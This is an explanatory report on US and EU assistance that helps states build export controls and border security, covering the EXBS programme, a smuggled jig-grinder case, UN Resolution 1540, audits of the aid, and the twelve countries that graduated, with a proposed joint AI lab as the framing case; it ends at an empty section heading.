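# Helping candidate states meet security and export-control standards: US and EU assistance, and the case of a joint AI lab

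## What security and export-control assistance is, and how a recipient is judged

Capacity-building assistance is training, advice, equipment or money meant to help a government do a task it could not do well before. In security, these tasks include guarding sensitive materials and facilities, watching borders, and running export controls. Export controls are rules that require government permission before listed or suspect goods, software or technology leave a country. The United States has paid for such work abroad since the 1990s, mainly through the State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme. The European Union has run its own programmes since 2004.

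Some governments only receive this aid. Others are also candidates, meaning states that want to join a body with entry standards, such as the EU. That body later assesses whether they meet its standards, and it may also have funded the aid that helped them do so. A joint AI lab, a proposed institution in which several states would develop or hold frontier AI systems together, would be in the same position if it made security a condition of entry and helped applicants meet it.

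### One machine on its way to Russia

Much of the aid concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. In 2018 Stanislav Romanyuk, a Ukrainian who ran a trading company in Estonia, and two Latvians began trying to send one such item, a jig grinder made in Connecticut, to a company in Russia. The US Justice Department, announcing charges in 2022, described it as a high-precision computer-controlled grinding machine, controlled because of its use in nuclear proliferation and defence programmes. According to Legal Newsline's *Ukrainian sentenced for role in illegal export scheme involving precision machinery* (2024), exporting the machine to Russia requires a US licence but exporting it to an EU country does not, so the group named a Latvian firm, CNC Weld, as the recipient.

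Sending the grinder to Russia without a licence was a crime only because the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made it one. A weak state may have a law that covers rifles and shells but not grinding machines, or one written only for physical shipments. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which other states often use as a model, emailing controlled technology abroad also counts as an export, as does even describing it over the telephone. Foreign lawyers can help to draft such provisions. The State Department's 2008 fact sheet *The EXBS Program* credits the programme with helping dozens of countries to write and implement new laws and regulations.

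An official then has to know whether the machine is on the control list. The EU's list merges those of four informal groups of supplier states: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and dual-use goods. Compiling such a list from scratch takes engineers years, but a state can copy an existing one, and *Elaborating a Strategic Trade System of Dual-Use Items* (Michel, Paile-Calvo and Vella, 2024) notes that many have copied the EU's. However, the EU list keeps changing. The 2025 update added items on which the supplier groups had failed to reach unanimity, according to ESU's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The next update is due to take effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master*. A state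 that copied the list once and has nobody to revise it still controls only the items listed at that time. Aid can supply experts to revise the list, and others on call to help customs officers identify goods.

If the grinder had fallen just short of the precision that the list specifies, a catch-all clause could still have covered it. Under Article 4 of the European Union regulation, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item once the authorities inform the exporter that it is or may be intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority decides whether to require a licence. A state can easily copy this clause into its law, but using it requires knowing that a buyer with an ordinary name is a front. Small states may lack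 that intelligence, or hold it in a service that does not share it with the licensing office. Training can teach officials the warning signs and bring the two offices together, but it cannot give them intelligence sources.

If the sellers had declared the true destination, they would have had to apply for a licence. EU rules require applicants to name the end-user, the country and the intended use, normally with an end-use statement. The licensing authority weighs sanctions, treaty commitments, foreign policy and the risk of diversion, meaning that the goods go to a different user or are put to a different use from the one declared. It must also check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical deal and, if so, consult that state, which normally has ten working days to reply. This work requires case officers, files and regular correspondence with colleagues abroad. Donors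 offer workshops, licensing software and staff exchanges, and the EU also lends serving officials to candidate administrations under an instrument called twinning.

The end-user check was the weak point in the grinder's case. On paper, the buyer was a company in a friendly country. Legal Newsline reports that one of the Latvians travelled to Connecticut in August 2019 to repeat that story in person, although the money had been wired from Russia. Officials can't detect a lie like this from a form. Someone has to ask whether the firm has any use for the machine and who is paying, and officials in the importing state are usually best placed to do so. Michel and colleagues write that the importing state usually identifies the end-user in an official act before the first export, and the exporting state approves the export only if the importing state has its own controls against unauthorised re-export.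 Firms therefore lose access to technology if their state's officials cannot vouch for them. Assistance in this area means training officials to verify companies and helping them explain the rules to industry.

US and Latvian authorities intercepted the grinder in Riga before it could leave for Russia, the Justice Department later reported. Customs officers are central at this point because they have the basic legal power to detect, inspect and stop shipments, though Michel and colleagues add that most customs administrations have no authority to investigate. Donors can supply cargo scanners, vehicles and radios. Officers also need knowledge, which is harder to supply. A scan can show them a heavy machine tool, but not its tolerances or its real buyer.

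If the authorities only seize the goods, a smuggler loses one machine. In November 2024 a US court sentenced Romanyuk to 33 months in prison, according to the IRS (2024). He was sentenced six years after the scheme began, in a case that took investigators from three countries. The case also led to the forfeiture of roughly $826,000 tied to the purchase, some of which went to Estonia as aid for Ukraine, Legal Newsline reports. A state new to this work may have an export law without penalties, or penalties that no prosecutor has asked a court to apply. Donors can train prosecutors and run mock cases, but they cannot decide to charge a well-connected exporter.

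### What Resolution 1540 requires

Every state is required to have such a system under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution's main purpose is to keep terrorists and other non-state actors from obtaining nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must outlaw such activity, account for and physically protect sensitive materials, police their borders against trafficking, and control exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, with end-user controls and criminal or civil penalties. The resolution calls on states to develop control lists where necessary, but does not require them to.

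Paragraph 7 is the basis for assistance. It recognises that some states may need help and invites others "in a position to do so" to offer it in response to specific requests. Every state must have controls, but no state has to help another, and a state that never asks for help has no claim to it.

The resolution also set up a Council committee, at first for no more than two years, to report on implementation, and called on states to send the committee a first report within six months. *The EXBS Program* recounts that the committee's first report, in April 2006, found considerable weaknesses in controls over trade and borders. The Council has since renewed the committee's mandate several times, most recently in Resolution 2663 of 2022, which extends it to November 2032.

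The resolution requires national measures to be "appropriate" and "effective" but defines neither word. Michel and colleagues find no internationally agreed checklist elsewhere, including in the treaties and the supplier groups' guidelines. Anyone judging a state's export controls must therefore first choose criteria, and two honest judges may choose different ones.

### Why states fall short

Whether aid can close the gap depends on what causes it, which political scientists have debated for three decades. In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argued that governments mostly intend to keep the agreements they sign. When they fail, the usual reasons are unclear rules, the time that social and economic change takes, and a lack of capacity, including trained staff, money and administrative reach. They recommended managing the problem with clearer rules, patient discussion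 and technical help, and considered sanctions costly and mostly irrelevant.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance looks high because most agreements require little that states would not have done anyway. When an agreement requires a real change in behaviour, they argued, the temptation to cheat grows with the size of the change, and only a credible penalty makes a state comply. On this view, a government may have left its licensing office empty on purpose, because its ports earn money from cargo that moves quickly and without questions.

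The two accounts predict different results from aid. If the obstacle is capacity, a state that gets training and scanners should improve whether or not a reward is on offer, and should keep most of the gain after the donors leave. If the obstacle is incentive, the state will accept the scanners and pass a law, but enforce it only as far as some reward or penalty makes enforcement worthwhile. The best test would compare two states with similar aid and similar starting points, only one of which expects a reward, and then check that state again some years after it has received the reward.

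A new law is poor evidence for either theory, because a government gives up little by passing one and aid should produce laws under both. The theories differ on what happens when an official has to stop a profitable shipment.

People who work on these programmes tend to see lack of will and lack of capacity together. Holtom and Mićić (2012), in *European Union Arms Export Control Outreach Activities in Eastern and South Eastern Europe*, list three common obstacles on the recipient's side: lack of political will or interest, lack of expertise or qualified staff, and corruption. Only the second is plainly a matter of capacity. Michel and colleagues, whose manual the EU funded, advise making the economic case for controls at the highest political level, with access to advanced technology as the reward. That advice would be unnecessary if every government already wanted controls and lacked only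 the means. The two obstacles also overlap in practice. A ministry that has had no licensing budget for ten years lacks capacity today because licensing was not a priority in those years.

### Four measures of success

Donors and evaluators use the word "success" for at least four different things.

| Measure | What an evaluator would count | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activities delivered | Courses held, scanners installed, officials trained | Whether anyone uses the training or the scanner |
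| Laws adopted | Statutes, control lists and penalties in force | Whether anyone applies them |
| Performance in practice | Risky licences refused, suspect cargo opened, cases brought to court | Whether smugglers simply changed route |
| Diversion prevented | Sensitive goods that did not reach a forbidden user | Very little, but hardly anyone can observe it |

The first two are easy to document, and programmes rely on them in their publicity. *The EXBS Program* mostly lists training and equipment provided and laws drafted, though it also mentions seizures of radioactive material. Performance in practice is harder to document, because an evaluator has to read licensing files, watch inspections, or send a fictitious application through the system to see whether anyone refuses it.

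Diversion prevented is the purpose of the assistance and the hardest of the four to observe. A shipment that gets through undetected leaves no record, and neither does a smuggler deterred by the new controls. Seizures are a poor substitute, because their number is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that officials catch, and an evaluator normally knows only the product. In an invented example, smugglers make 100 attempts a year before the aid and officials catch 10 per cent, so 10 machines are seized and 90 are lost. After the aid, officials catch half, and attempts fall to 20 because most smugglers stay away. There are still 10 seizures, but only 10 machines are lost, a drop of almost nine-tenths. A rise in seizures is also ambiguous, since officials may be catching a larger share or smugglers may be making more attempts.

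Even a perfect count inside one country would not show how much the assistance achieved. Smugglers who avoid Riga may use another port, so better controls in Latvia may do little to reduce smuggling overall. It is also hard to tell how much any one form of assistance contributed to an interception. The Riga case involved US investigators as well as Latvian authorities, and nobody can know whether the grinder would have got through without a given training course.

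### Who helps and who judges

The last measure is mostly unavailable, so a verdict on a state's controls depends on the other three and on the judgement of the assessor, whoever decides whether the state meets the standard. The helper assists the state in meeting it. When one organisation does both, there is a self-review threat, which is the risk that an assessor judges its own earlier advice or work too kindly. Accountants use the same term when auditors check books that their own firm helped to prepare.

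An official from a membership body might spend a year in a candidate's trade ministry designing its procedure for checking end-users, and be sent back two years later to rate the ministry. If she finds that the procedure accepts a company's own word about what it will do with a machine, the same gap that let the jig grinder out of Connecticut, she can mark the ministry down only by reporting that her own design was faulty. She could go easy on it without being dishonest, because she chose the procedure thinking it was sound and may still think so. But she also knows the ministry better than a stranger would, including which files to ask for, and barring her from the assessment would lose that knowledge along with the bias.

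## How the US programme trains licensing and enforcement officials

EXBS cannot offer membership to the countries it helps. The State Department makes only one formal decision about them, that they have met the standard and no longer need funding, and bases it partly on outside assessments by the University of Georgia. The programme therefore lets us examine assistance largely apart from the job of judging countries, including how a donor picks countries and trains their officials, and whether it can tell afterwards if the training helped.

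### Origins, money and partners

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it had, by some estimates, about 30,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of weapons-usable material. Some of its successor states had not yet agreed on borders with their neighbours. The US Defense Department began sending detection equipment and trainers in the mid-1990s, and the State and Energy Departments followed. EXBS started in the same region, and its funding rose from $3 million in fiscal year 1998 to $40.1 million in fiscal year 2001, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

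Funding grew faster than the agencies could spend it. The US Customs Service, which did much of the training, entered fiscal year 2002 with $33.1 million unspent, including $26.5 million it had not yet committed. Customs officials blamed recipient governments that had not signed the necessary agreements and late transfers from the State Department. Customs and State officials also considered some carry-over normal, since the agencies had two or three years to spend each transfer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the State Department received a further $24.7 million in emergency funds and set aside $21.5 million of it for six countries.

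In a December 2008 brochure, EXBS described itself as a global programme that had worked with over sixty countries. The brochure's map marks both former and current partners, so this total includes countries that were no longer receiving help.

### From threat assessment to training course

Most of the decisions in the US programme come before any trainer travels. The White House's *Export Control Assistance*, a 2004 review of the programme with notes added over the next few years, gives enough detail to follow a country through the process.

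The State Department office that runs EXBS first chooses which countries to help. It looks for weak export and border controls in states that make or supply sensitive goods, or that lie on a route such goods are likely to take. It also considers whether the state could fix the weakness without American help, and whether it is likely to do so. A farming country with no export law and no busy port would rank low, because few sensitive goods pass through it. A rich port state with the same gap might also rank low, because it could buy its own scanners.

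Next, the office works out what each country's controls lack. From fiscal year 2007, the officer responsible for each country led a meeting of US agencies on the threat there, the gaps in its controls and its "absorption rate", meaning how much aid its officials could use. The office also took recommendations from the University of Georgia's reports. For 2007 and 2008, it expected only three full assessments, alongside 21 partial ones.

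The office then ranks the gaps and writes an annual plan for the country that assigns an activity to each gap. If customs officers cannot recognise a controlled machine tool, for instance, the plan might include a course in identifying goods. The office sends the plan to the other agencies as a cable for clearance. A working group chaired by the State Department, with members from Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the intelligence agencies, checks it for duplication. The under secretary for arms control approves the money. Congress sees the sum requested for each country and a summary of what it will buy.

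The State Department has other agencies and contractors deliver much of the assistance under its Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme. The department must commit EXBS money within the fiscal year, and agencies that receive it have had two years to commit it to particular purchases and courses. In 2003 the department also hired two firms to compete for each order of training or equipment, partly because some agencies had been delivering badly. Those contracts took 22 per cent of EXBS funding in fiscal year 2003 and 52 per cent the year after.

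The US programme often assigns an adviser to a recipient country. In 2002, GAO found that the Customs Service had stationed 22 advisers, covering 25 countries, at the State Department's expense. Most were retired US customs officers. They listed what the host country's border services needed and made sure that the right people attended courses, since a ministry may treat the trip as a perk. They also kept an inventory of donated equipment and arranged repairs.

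The advisers and contractors report to Washington every month, and the agencies file financial reports every quarter. If the reports suggest that the host government is not committed, programme managers can recommend withholding the money or spending it elsewhere. The White House review gives no example of a country that lost money this way, and its standard for commitment is fairly low. A host shows commitment by taking part in activities, making the improvements they aim at and, in some cases, signing an agreement. Attending a free course takes little effort, and a government that does not want its ports supervised would have little reason to mind losing the aid.

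### Five areas of work

EXBS divides its work into five areas: laws and regulations, licensing, enforcement, cooperation between government and industry, and coordination among a country's agencies. In 2008 it offered nearly 100 kinds of activity and training in these areas.

Legal help now often extends beyond export law. In June 2026 the State Department offered about $2.44 million for work in the Philippines, Cambodia, Malaysia and Taiwan. According to the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation's *EXBS Legal & Regulatory Support* (2026), weak export controls or weak investment screening in the first three could let dual-use goods, advanced technology and critical minerals reach the wrong buyers. Investment screening, a government's review of foreign purchases of local firms, matters because a buyer who cannot get a licence for a machine may be able to buy the company that owns it.

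For licensing, EXBS supplies experts, training, equipment and software. An office that keeps applications on paper has trouble checking whether it refused the same buyer two years ago under a slightly different name. Software can make those records searchable and pass an application between the ministries that need to comment on it. EXBS therefore also counts its "licensing automation software" as a way to help agencies communicate. But the software holds only what people enter, so it would have listed the jig grinder's buyer as a Latvian welding firm.

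US Customs instructors teach enforcement officers to search vehicles by hand, look inside fuel tanks with fibre-optic scopes, run x-ray vans and follow smugglers across rough terrain between crossing points. They also train local instructors, because American courses can't reach every officer. GAO reports that the Customs Service trained over 2,970 officers from more than 25 countries between 1996 and 2001, though the Defense Department paid for part of this training.

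Much of that early training concerned radiation detection, which does not help officers recognise a controlled machine tool that looks ordinary. The Energy Department tried to fill the gap in Russia with a printed guidebook for 300 customs officers on equipment useful for making nuclear weapons. Twenty-five years later, EXBS is still working on the same problem. The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion* (2026) seeks someone to build a smartphone application to help frontline officers identify controlled goods. The same project would teach export control authorities to find suspicious patterns in trade data, which might have exposed a welding company's sudden import of a precision grinder.

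That project also trains officials to approach the companies they regulate. Firms see orders first, so a sales manager who knows the warning signs can stop a deal before any official hears of it. *Export Control and Related Border Security*, the White House budget office's entry for the programme, also lists outreach to help companies understand their obligations.

EXBS gives training and equipment to joint working groups and task forces to improve coordination inside a government. It also runs conferences where licensing and customs officials from different countries meet, such as the ninth in its series on export controls, held in Croatia in 2008. Officials can make contacts there whom they can call when they need to find out quickly whether a foreign buyer is genuine.

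### The 2002 review of aid against nuclear smuggling

GAO examined all US aid against nuclear smuggling, not just EXBS. Six agencies had spent $86.1 million in about 30 countries between fiscal years 1992 and 2001. EXBS had directly spent only $2.7 million of this, although the State Department had also passed $58.8 million to other agencies for their own work. Some of the EXBS money bought vans with radiation detectors, three for Russia and one for Poland. GAO's staff visited four countries, including Russia, and spoke to officials from 17 recipients.

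GAO found equipment that worked. At Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, Russian officials hid a radioactive source in a briefcase, with GAO's knowledge, and the alarm went off as the briefcase passed the monitor. In another country, monitors from the Defense Department detected radioactive material in a truck two days after they went into service. In 1999, customs officers who had taken a US course in searching vehicles found weapons-usable material in the boot of a car.

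They also found a great deal of waste. Monitors meant for Lithuania sat in the basement of the US embassy for about two years while the State Department and the Lithuanian border service argued over a $12,600 power supply. In Bulgaria a monitor stood on a road that was not due to open for another year and a half. About half of the pedestrian monitors sent to one former Soviet country were never installed or did not work, and its officials said they had received more than they could use. Two countries had trouble running detection vans in the cold. One moved its vans, which had cost about $900,000, to a warmer region but could still run them for only nine months of the year, while the other put its van back in the shipping crate. GAO does not name these two countries, so it is unclear whether EXBS bought the vans.

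American officials called the practice behind much of this "drop and run". The agencies delivered equipment and relied on the host country to report faults, but received no reports. A Defense Department official told a conference in January 2002 that in some places staff used expensive equipment only when a US delegation was visiting. Elsewhere it sat unused because it lacked batteries or nobody had learned to use it. One customs official believed that the monitors gave off dangerous radiation, although they only detect it.

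The adviser scheme was partly a remedy for this, and it suits problems of capacity, since an adviser can order batteries or explain that the monitor is harmless. Other problems had more to do with officials' willingness to do the job. An official told GAO that border staff at one crossing had switched off the detector in exchange for a bottle of alcohol, and Russia had dismissed about 1,500 customs officers for corruption in 1998. The Customs Service added an anti-corruption course in fiscal year 2002, but such training may do little, because guards who take bribes usually already know they shouldn't.

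Two advisers told GAO that their hosts had ignored requests for data on what the monitors detected. Without such data, the donors could not tell what their equipment achieved. Energy Department officials cited more than 275 detections in Russia, including contaminated scrap metal and irradiated cargo, but doubted that the Russians were telling them everything. A border official from another country estimated that a determined nuclear smuggler had a 90 per cent chance of getting past his controls. This was one official's guess, but it is the review's only estimate of how much smuggling goes undetected.

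The donors had failed to coordinate. The Defense Department installed monitors at three crossings in one country before the State Department official who chaired the coordinating group heard about it. The State Department's own monitors detected only gamma radiation, while the Energy Department's also detected neutrons and so were better at finding plutonium. State officials chose their monitors because they cost less and because some of the border posts lacked both electricity and technicians. But Energy officials said they would replace the cheaper monitors if their programme expanded into those countries, in which case the United States would have paid twice.

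GAO recommended a single government-wide plan with performance measures, maintenance costs and an exit strategy for each country. It also asked for assurances from recipients that they would share detection data. The State Department accepted all the recommendations but complained that GAO had given it too little credit for recent progress.

Two years later the White House review rated EXBS "Effective", with full marks for design, planning and management. It also cited GAO's work as evidence that independent evaluations had found no major flaws in the programme's design. The two assessments are just about compatible, since GAO had criticised six agencies together and an interagency plan for nuclear detection existed in draft by 2003. But the White House relied heavily on the programme's own plans, procedures and reports. One of the review's main measures was the time EXBS took to deliver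 equipment and training, which the programme was to cut by two months a year. According to a later note, EXBS no longer tracks this figure.

GAO has strong evidence on radiation monitors but little on licensing offices. Its staff could easily see when a scanner was in a crate, but there is no sign that they read any licensing files.

### Aid to Ukraine in 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, American officials could no longer visit much of the equipment they had given to Ukraine. In March 2024, the State Department's Office of Inspector General published its *Audit of the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation Administration of Assistance*, which covers the bureau that then housed EXBS. Between February and December 2022, the bureau administered more than $82 million for Ukraine and its neighbours through 68 grants, contracts and agreements. The auditors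 examined the 15 largest, worth $64 million.

EXBS provided only part of this money. Two other offices in the bureau also sent aid, one of them from a contingency fund for urgent cases. The audit attributes five agreements with the Justice Department's police-training programme to EXBS. These were worth almost $12.3 million, or about 19 per cent of the sample, and paid for equipment, expertise and training for Ukraine's customs service and its border guard, including the maritime branch. That figure may be a little high, because one of the agreements, worth $2.6 million, has the contingency fund's initials in its reference number. EXBS may also have funded some of the 53 smaller awards outside the sample, which together came to about $18 million.

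The best-known finding is that recipients of grants and cooperative agreements had not compared their achievements with the award's goals in their progress reports, as their terms required. The bureau had also not asked its main contractor, Culmen International, to assess its progress or the problems it met. Officials replied that they talked to these organisations all the time and knew how the work was going. The auditors answered that this knowledge is lost when staff leave, and that the bureau could not measure progress without a written comparison.

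This criticism did not apply to the EXBS agreements, because a footnote in the audit exempts agreements between federal agencies. The reports on those agreements covered each objective and described problems along with plans to correct them, so EXBS's share of the money was among the better documented. The footnote does not cover whether the border guard caught more contraband, though that would have been a poor measure during an invasion.

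The other two findings do concern EXBS. Before the war, staff could take equipment to Ukraine and return to check on it. In 2022 they had to rely on signed receipts, photographs, video calls and the recipients' own reports. An April 2022 agreement gave the border guard almost $1.38 million of equipment on condition that the guard use it to intercept illicit traffic in controlled items. The bureau kept the right to inspect the equipment but could not send anyone to do so at the time. During the audit it had one local employee in Kyiv and two who had moved to Bucharest. It later told the auditors that visits had resumed, though it had not yet given them evidence.

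The bureau had also rated the risks of its grants and cooperative agreements as low to medium, partly because of its long experience with partners. Officials told the auditors that the border guard had been a regular partner throughout EXBS's 20 years of work there. A familiar partner is less risky than an untested one, but the same officials had chosen and trained the partner they were rating, and the auditors could not check the ratings because the bureau had documented so little of its reasoning. The value of the equipment and supplies that the bureau provided had also risen from $447,714 in fiscal year 2021 to almost $28.3 million in fiscal year 2022, about 63 times as much, so experience with the smaller amount was weak evidence of the risks of the larger one. The Inspector General recommended that the bureau reassess the risks, and the bureau agreed.

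Because EXBS money falls under the Foreign Assistance Act, US officials must screen any foreign security unit for gross violations of human rights before assisting it, a check that the contingency fund did not require. The auditors confirmed that the officials had screened the border guard.

### The programme in late 2026

On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development assistance. The EXBS programme survived the pause, though it is unclear how much of its work was interrupted. By 3 July the department was inviting applications for two new EXBS awards of between $1.38 million and $5.92 million each, in the Bureau of International Security-Nonproliferation's notice *Impeding MCF Through STCs* (2025). MCF stands for military-civil fusion, China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, and STCs are strategic trade controls, another name for export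 controls.

In its July 2025 reorganisation, the State Department merged that bureau with its arms-control bureau to form the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. Thomas DiNanno, the official in charge, told senators in March 2026 that the two bureaus had often been at odds (DiNanno 2026, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). He also credited the new bureau with preventing the diversion of technology and dual-use goods worth hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is hard for outsiders to check, and it covers diplomatic protests and other work as well as training.

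EXBS kept its name inside the new bureau. One notice of June 2026 uses the name in its title, and another, the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain* (2026), lists the office seeking applicants as "ACN/EXBS". However, the programme's number in the federal catalogue of grants changed from 19.901 to 19.317, and its title there became slightly shorter. Anyone who searched only under the old number could easily conclude that the programme had closed.

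Four notices from 2026, on legal support, data analysis, minerals and protecting American technology from China, give an idea of the current work. Sweetspot's *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion* (2026), a commercial copy of the China notice, gives its total as $4,032,350. The amounts for the largest two come from similar reposts, Grantable's *Export Controls and Investment Screening for Critical Minerals Supply Chain* and Granted AI's *Data Analytics & AI to Counter Global Diversion*.

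| Notice | Most it offers | Applications closed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory support | $2.44 million | 20 July 2026 | Export control and investment screening in the Philippines, Cambodia and Malaysia; technology diversion in Taiwan |
| Technology protection | $4.03 million | 20 July 2026 | Diversion checks in the Gulf; investment screening in the Americas; export controls in South East Asia and Mongolia |
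| Critical minerals | $5.41 million | 20 July 2026 | Export controls, customs checks and investment screening in producer and transit states |
| Data analysis | $5.9 million per award | 21 August 2026 | Trade-data training, a goods-identification app, outreach to industry |

If each notice led to one award at the maximum, the four awards would total about $17.8 million. The programme also pays for advisers and works through other federal agencies, as it did in Ukraine, so this total is not the EXBS budget. The State Department may not have spent even that much, because a notice only invites applications and the department can still decide to fund none of them.

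The technology-protection notice, *Strengthening U.S. Advanced Technology Protection from Chinese Diversion*, comes closest to advanced AI chips. The text that Sweetspot and Grantable reproduce does not mention EXBS, but the notice has the same catalogue number as those that do. Part of the money is to help the governments of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, carry out the conditions attached to US "AI" licences and stop American technology from moving on to China. The summary does not mention chips, but they are the most likely subject because they are the main AI product for which a Gulf buyer needs an American licence. The work was due to begin on 1 October 2026 at the earliest and last one to two years, so it can't have produced results yet.

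The Gulf states are also an unusual choice by the programme's old test of whether a country could close the gap without help. They can afford any scanner on the market, but they may lack trained staff, or a reason of their own to keep American technology away from China, a large trading partner. The United States can offer an incentive, because a government that cannot account for its chips may not get more of them. If controls in the Gulf improve, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a $4 million training project and how much from the prospect of more licences.

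The 2025 call for applications extended this work from chips to the companies that build AI models. According to HigherGov's *Impeding MCF Through STCs*, a fuller copy of the call, the awards were also to help firms developing AI models and advanced semiconductors to recognise and reduce the risk that unwelcome buyers acquire their technology. EXBS had worked with industry for years, but mainly to explain the rules on exporting goods. A trained model can leave a company without passing a customs post, so the x-ray vans and fuel-tank searches of the 1990s would not stop it.

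## The twelve countries that graduated from US assistance

Officials say a country has graduated when it meets the standard and leaves EXBS. The White House review of the programme lists twelve graduates. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland left in fiscal year 2004; Bulgaria and Romania in 2005; Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovenia in 2006; and Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia in 2007.

According to the same entry, all twelve had graduated "by the end of FY 2006". That cannot be right for the last three if they graduated in fiscal 2007, which began on 1 October 2006. The department may have made those decisions in one year and ended the funding in the next, or somebody may have extended the list without correcting the sentence above it. According to a shorter White House summary, there were five graduates through 2005, which agrees with the first part of the list. The discrepancy makes little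 difference to Malta, but it affects how far the programme beat its fiscal 2006 target of three graduates, because it had either four or seven that year.

Another entry in the review gives a target of doubling "the number of EXBS program countries" and reports that EXBS added twelve, "exceeding this goal by 200%". Adding twelve countries could double the programme only if it had started with twelve or fewer, but by 2002 its advisers alone covered 25. The entry makes more sense if the target was to double the number of graduates from three to six, since twelve is 200 per cent of six. If so, whoever wrote the entry confused countries leaving the programme with countries joining it.

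### How the University of Georgia assessed them

The programme relied on the University of Georgia's Center for International Trade and Security, which the White House calls a "neutral third party", to measure readiness. The centre assessed national export control systems in 2003 to set a baseline and was to repeat the assessments every other year, with every country reassessed by January 2006. Elsewhere the same review describes the assessments as annual.

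According to the review, the centre judged each system partly by whether it was "achieving performance targets", but the review does not say who set those targets or how many a country had to meet to graduate. It also does not give the centre's other criteria, its scoring scale or any country's result. It cites "Export Control System Standards" and the centre's report, *Nonproliferation Export Control Assessments, 2003*, but quotes neither.

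The phrase "international standards" does not make clear which standard was applied. Twenty years after the first graduations, *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) described an international standard on export controls as still only under discussion. Poland therefore met a standard chosen by the State Department, the centre or both together. It may have been a good one, but an outsider can't check that from the review.

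EXBS was still looking for measures in 2024, when it asked six final-year students at American University to identify ways of judging border security in its partner countries. Their report, *How to Measure Effective Border Security* (Caune, Flynn and colleagues, 2024), offers a table of partial measures and cites a specialist at a US national laboratory who told them that no single measure of success exists. The request is some evidence that EXBS had no settled test of readiness, though it may well have had other measures that it did not share with the students.

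The centre was outside the government, so its staff did not have to report a good year of graduations to the White House. It is less clear whether the centre depended on EXBS for money. The review does not state who paid it, or whether it also trained officials in the countries it rated. The best clue is a remark that EXBS "will accept" a certain number of assessments in 2007 and 2008, which suggests that EXBS ordered them, since agencies usually use this wording for work they have ordered. If EXBS was the customer, the centre had a reason to stay on good terms with it. That would not necessarily have made its reports kinder, since a critical report could also be used to argue for more aid and more assessments.

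The centre gave advice as well as ratings, so in the next round it would have been rating systems that EXBS had partly rebuilt on the centre's own recommendations. The self-review threat is mild because the centre did not draft the laws or run the licensing offices itself, but the centre was still less independent than "neutral third party" suggests.

The review also describes no checks on countries after they graduated. A government could have let its licensing office deteriorate in 2008 and still been counted among the programme's successes.

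### The count of graduates as a target

EXBS was rated "Effective", which according to the White House summary was the highest rating available, for programmes that set ambitious goals, achieve results, are well managed and improve efficiency. It scored 80 per cent for results. The questions of whether it had met its long-term and annual goals were answered "large extent" rather than yes.

The main long-term goal was the cumulative number of graduates, meaning countries whose controls met international standards. The rating is partly based on those graduations, so it isn't separate evidence that graduation meant success. It also dates from 2004, when only three of the twelve had graduated.

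A graduation target like this gives managers a reason to concentrate on countries that already nearly meet the standard, and to read borderline assessments generously. It gives them little reason to spend money on a transit state that is ten years from meeting the standard, even if far more contraband passes through it. But aid managers often find it hard to end assistance to a country, and a graduation target at least makes them consider when to stop.

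The record contains no example of the department graduating a country against the centre's advice, and I would expect any distortion to show up in individual cases like that. The numbers do not look especially manipulated either. The programme had annual graduation targets up to fiscal 2008, and it beat its 2006 target by at least one country. A manager who cared only about the targets might have held a few countries back for a year when fewer were ready.

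The choice of countries fits the incentive better. All twelve had just joined the EU or were about to, so they were probably among the easiest recipients to bring up to standard. But it also made sense to stop funding countries that were gaining a rich new sponsor in the EU. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to compare the centre's scores for the twelve with its scores for countries the department kept in the programme.

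### US aid, EU aid and membership

The twelve graduates are the same twelve countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007. Ten joined on 1 May 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania joined on 1 January 2007.

The EU's dual-use regulation, including its control list and catch-all clause, applied directly in each state from the day it joined. The new member still had to staff a licensing office and set penalties, but much of the legal work that EXBS offered came with membership. The EU had also been paying for its own advice and training, and the candidates had known for years that they could not join without adopting EU law. All twelve received American aid, European aid and the prospect of membership over roughly the same period, so we cannot tell from their success which of the three mattered.

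The White House review does not discuss the problem. Its question about duplication covers other federal, state, local or private efforts, which largely leaves out foreign donors. In response to a question comparing EXBS with programmes that had similar aims, the review states that there were none. There is some reason to think that US aid added to what the EU provided, since researchers later judged that the EU had not prepared the 2004 entrants well enough to control arms exports. However, that judgement does not show that US aid made up for the shortfall.

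The order of the graduations fits NATO membership somewhat better than EU membership. Bulgaria and Romania were the last of the twelve to join the EU, but they graduated more than a year before they joined and ahead of seven countries that were already members. The first three graduates had been in NATO since 1999, while Cyprus and Malta, which have never belonged to it, were in the last group. Slovakia is an exception, because it joined NATO on the same day as Bulgaria and graduated two years later. With only twelve cases, I would not make much of this.

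### What graduation brought

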